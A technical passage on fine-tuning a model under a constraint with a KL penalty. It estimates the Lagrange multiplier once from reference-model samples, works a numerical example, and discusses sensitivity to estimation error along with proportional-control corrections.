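where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The developer can sample responses from that model, score them, and use the scores to estimate the dual function. Training then runs once with λ fixed at the minimum. The loop that causes rotation is gone, and the scalarization fallacy doesn't apply because the KL penalty makes the best policy unique. If the original model picks A 90% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the right multiplier is 1.22, and training with that value leads to $p=1/2$.

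This approach has no way to correct a bad estimate of λ. In this example, an error of 0.04 in λ shifts $p$ by about 0.1, and at $\beta=0.01$ an error of 0.004 has the same effect. Small values of β also make the estimate noisier, because a few high-scoring samples dominate the exponential average. Even with the right λ, the trained model may fall short of the best policy and miss the constraint. A slow multiplier update with proportional control could correct these errors during training. It could start from the one-shot estimate, so that λ needs only a small adjustment.
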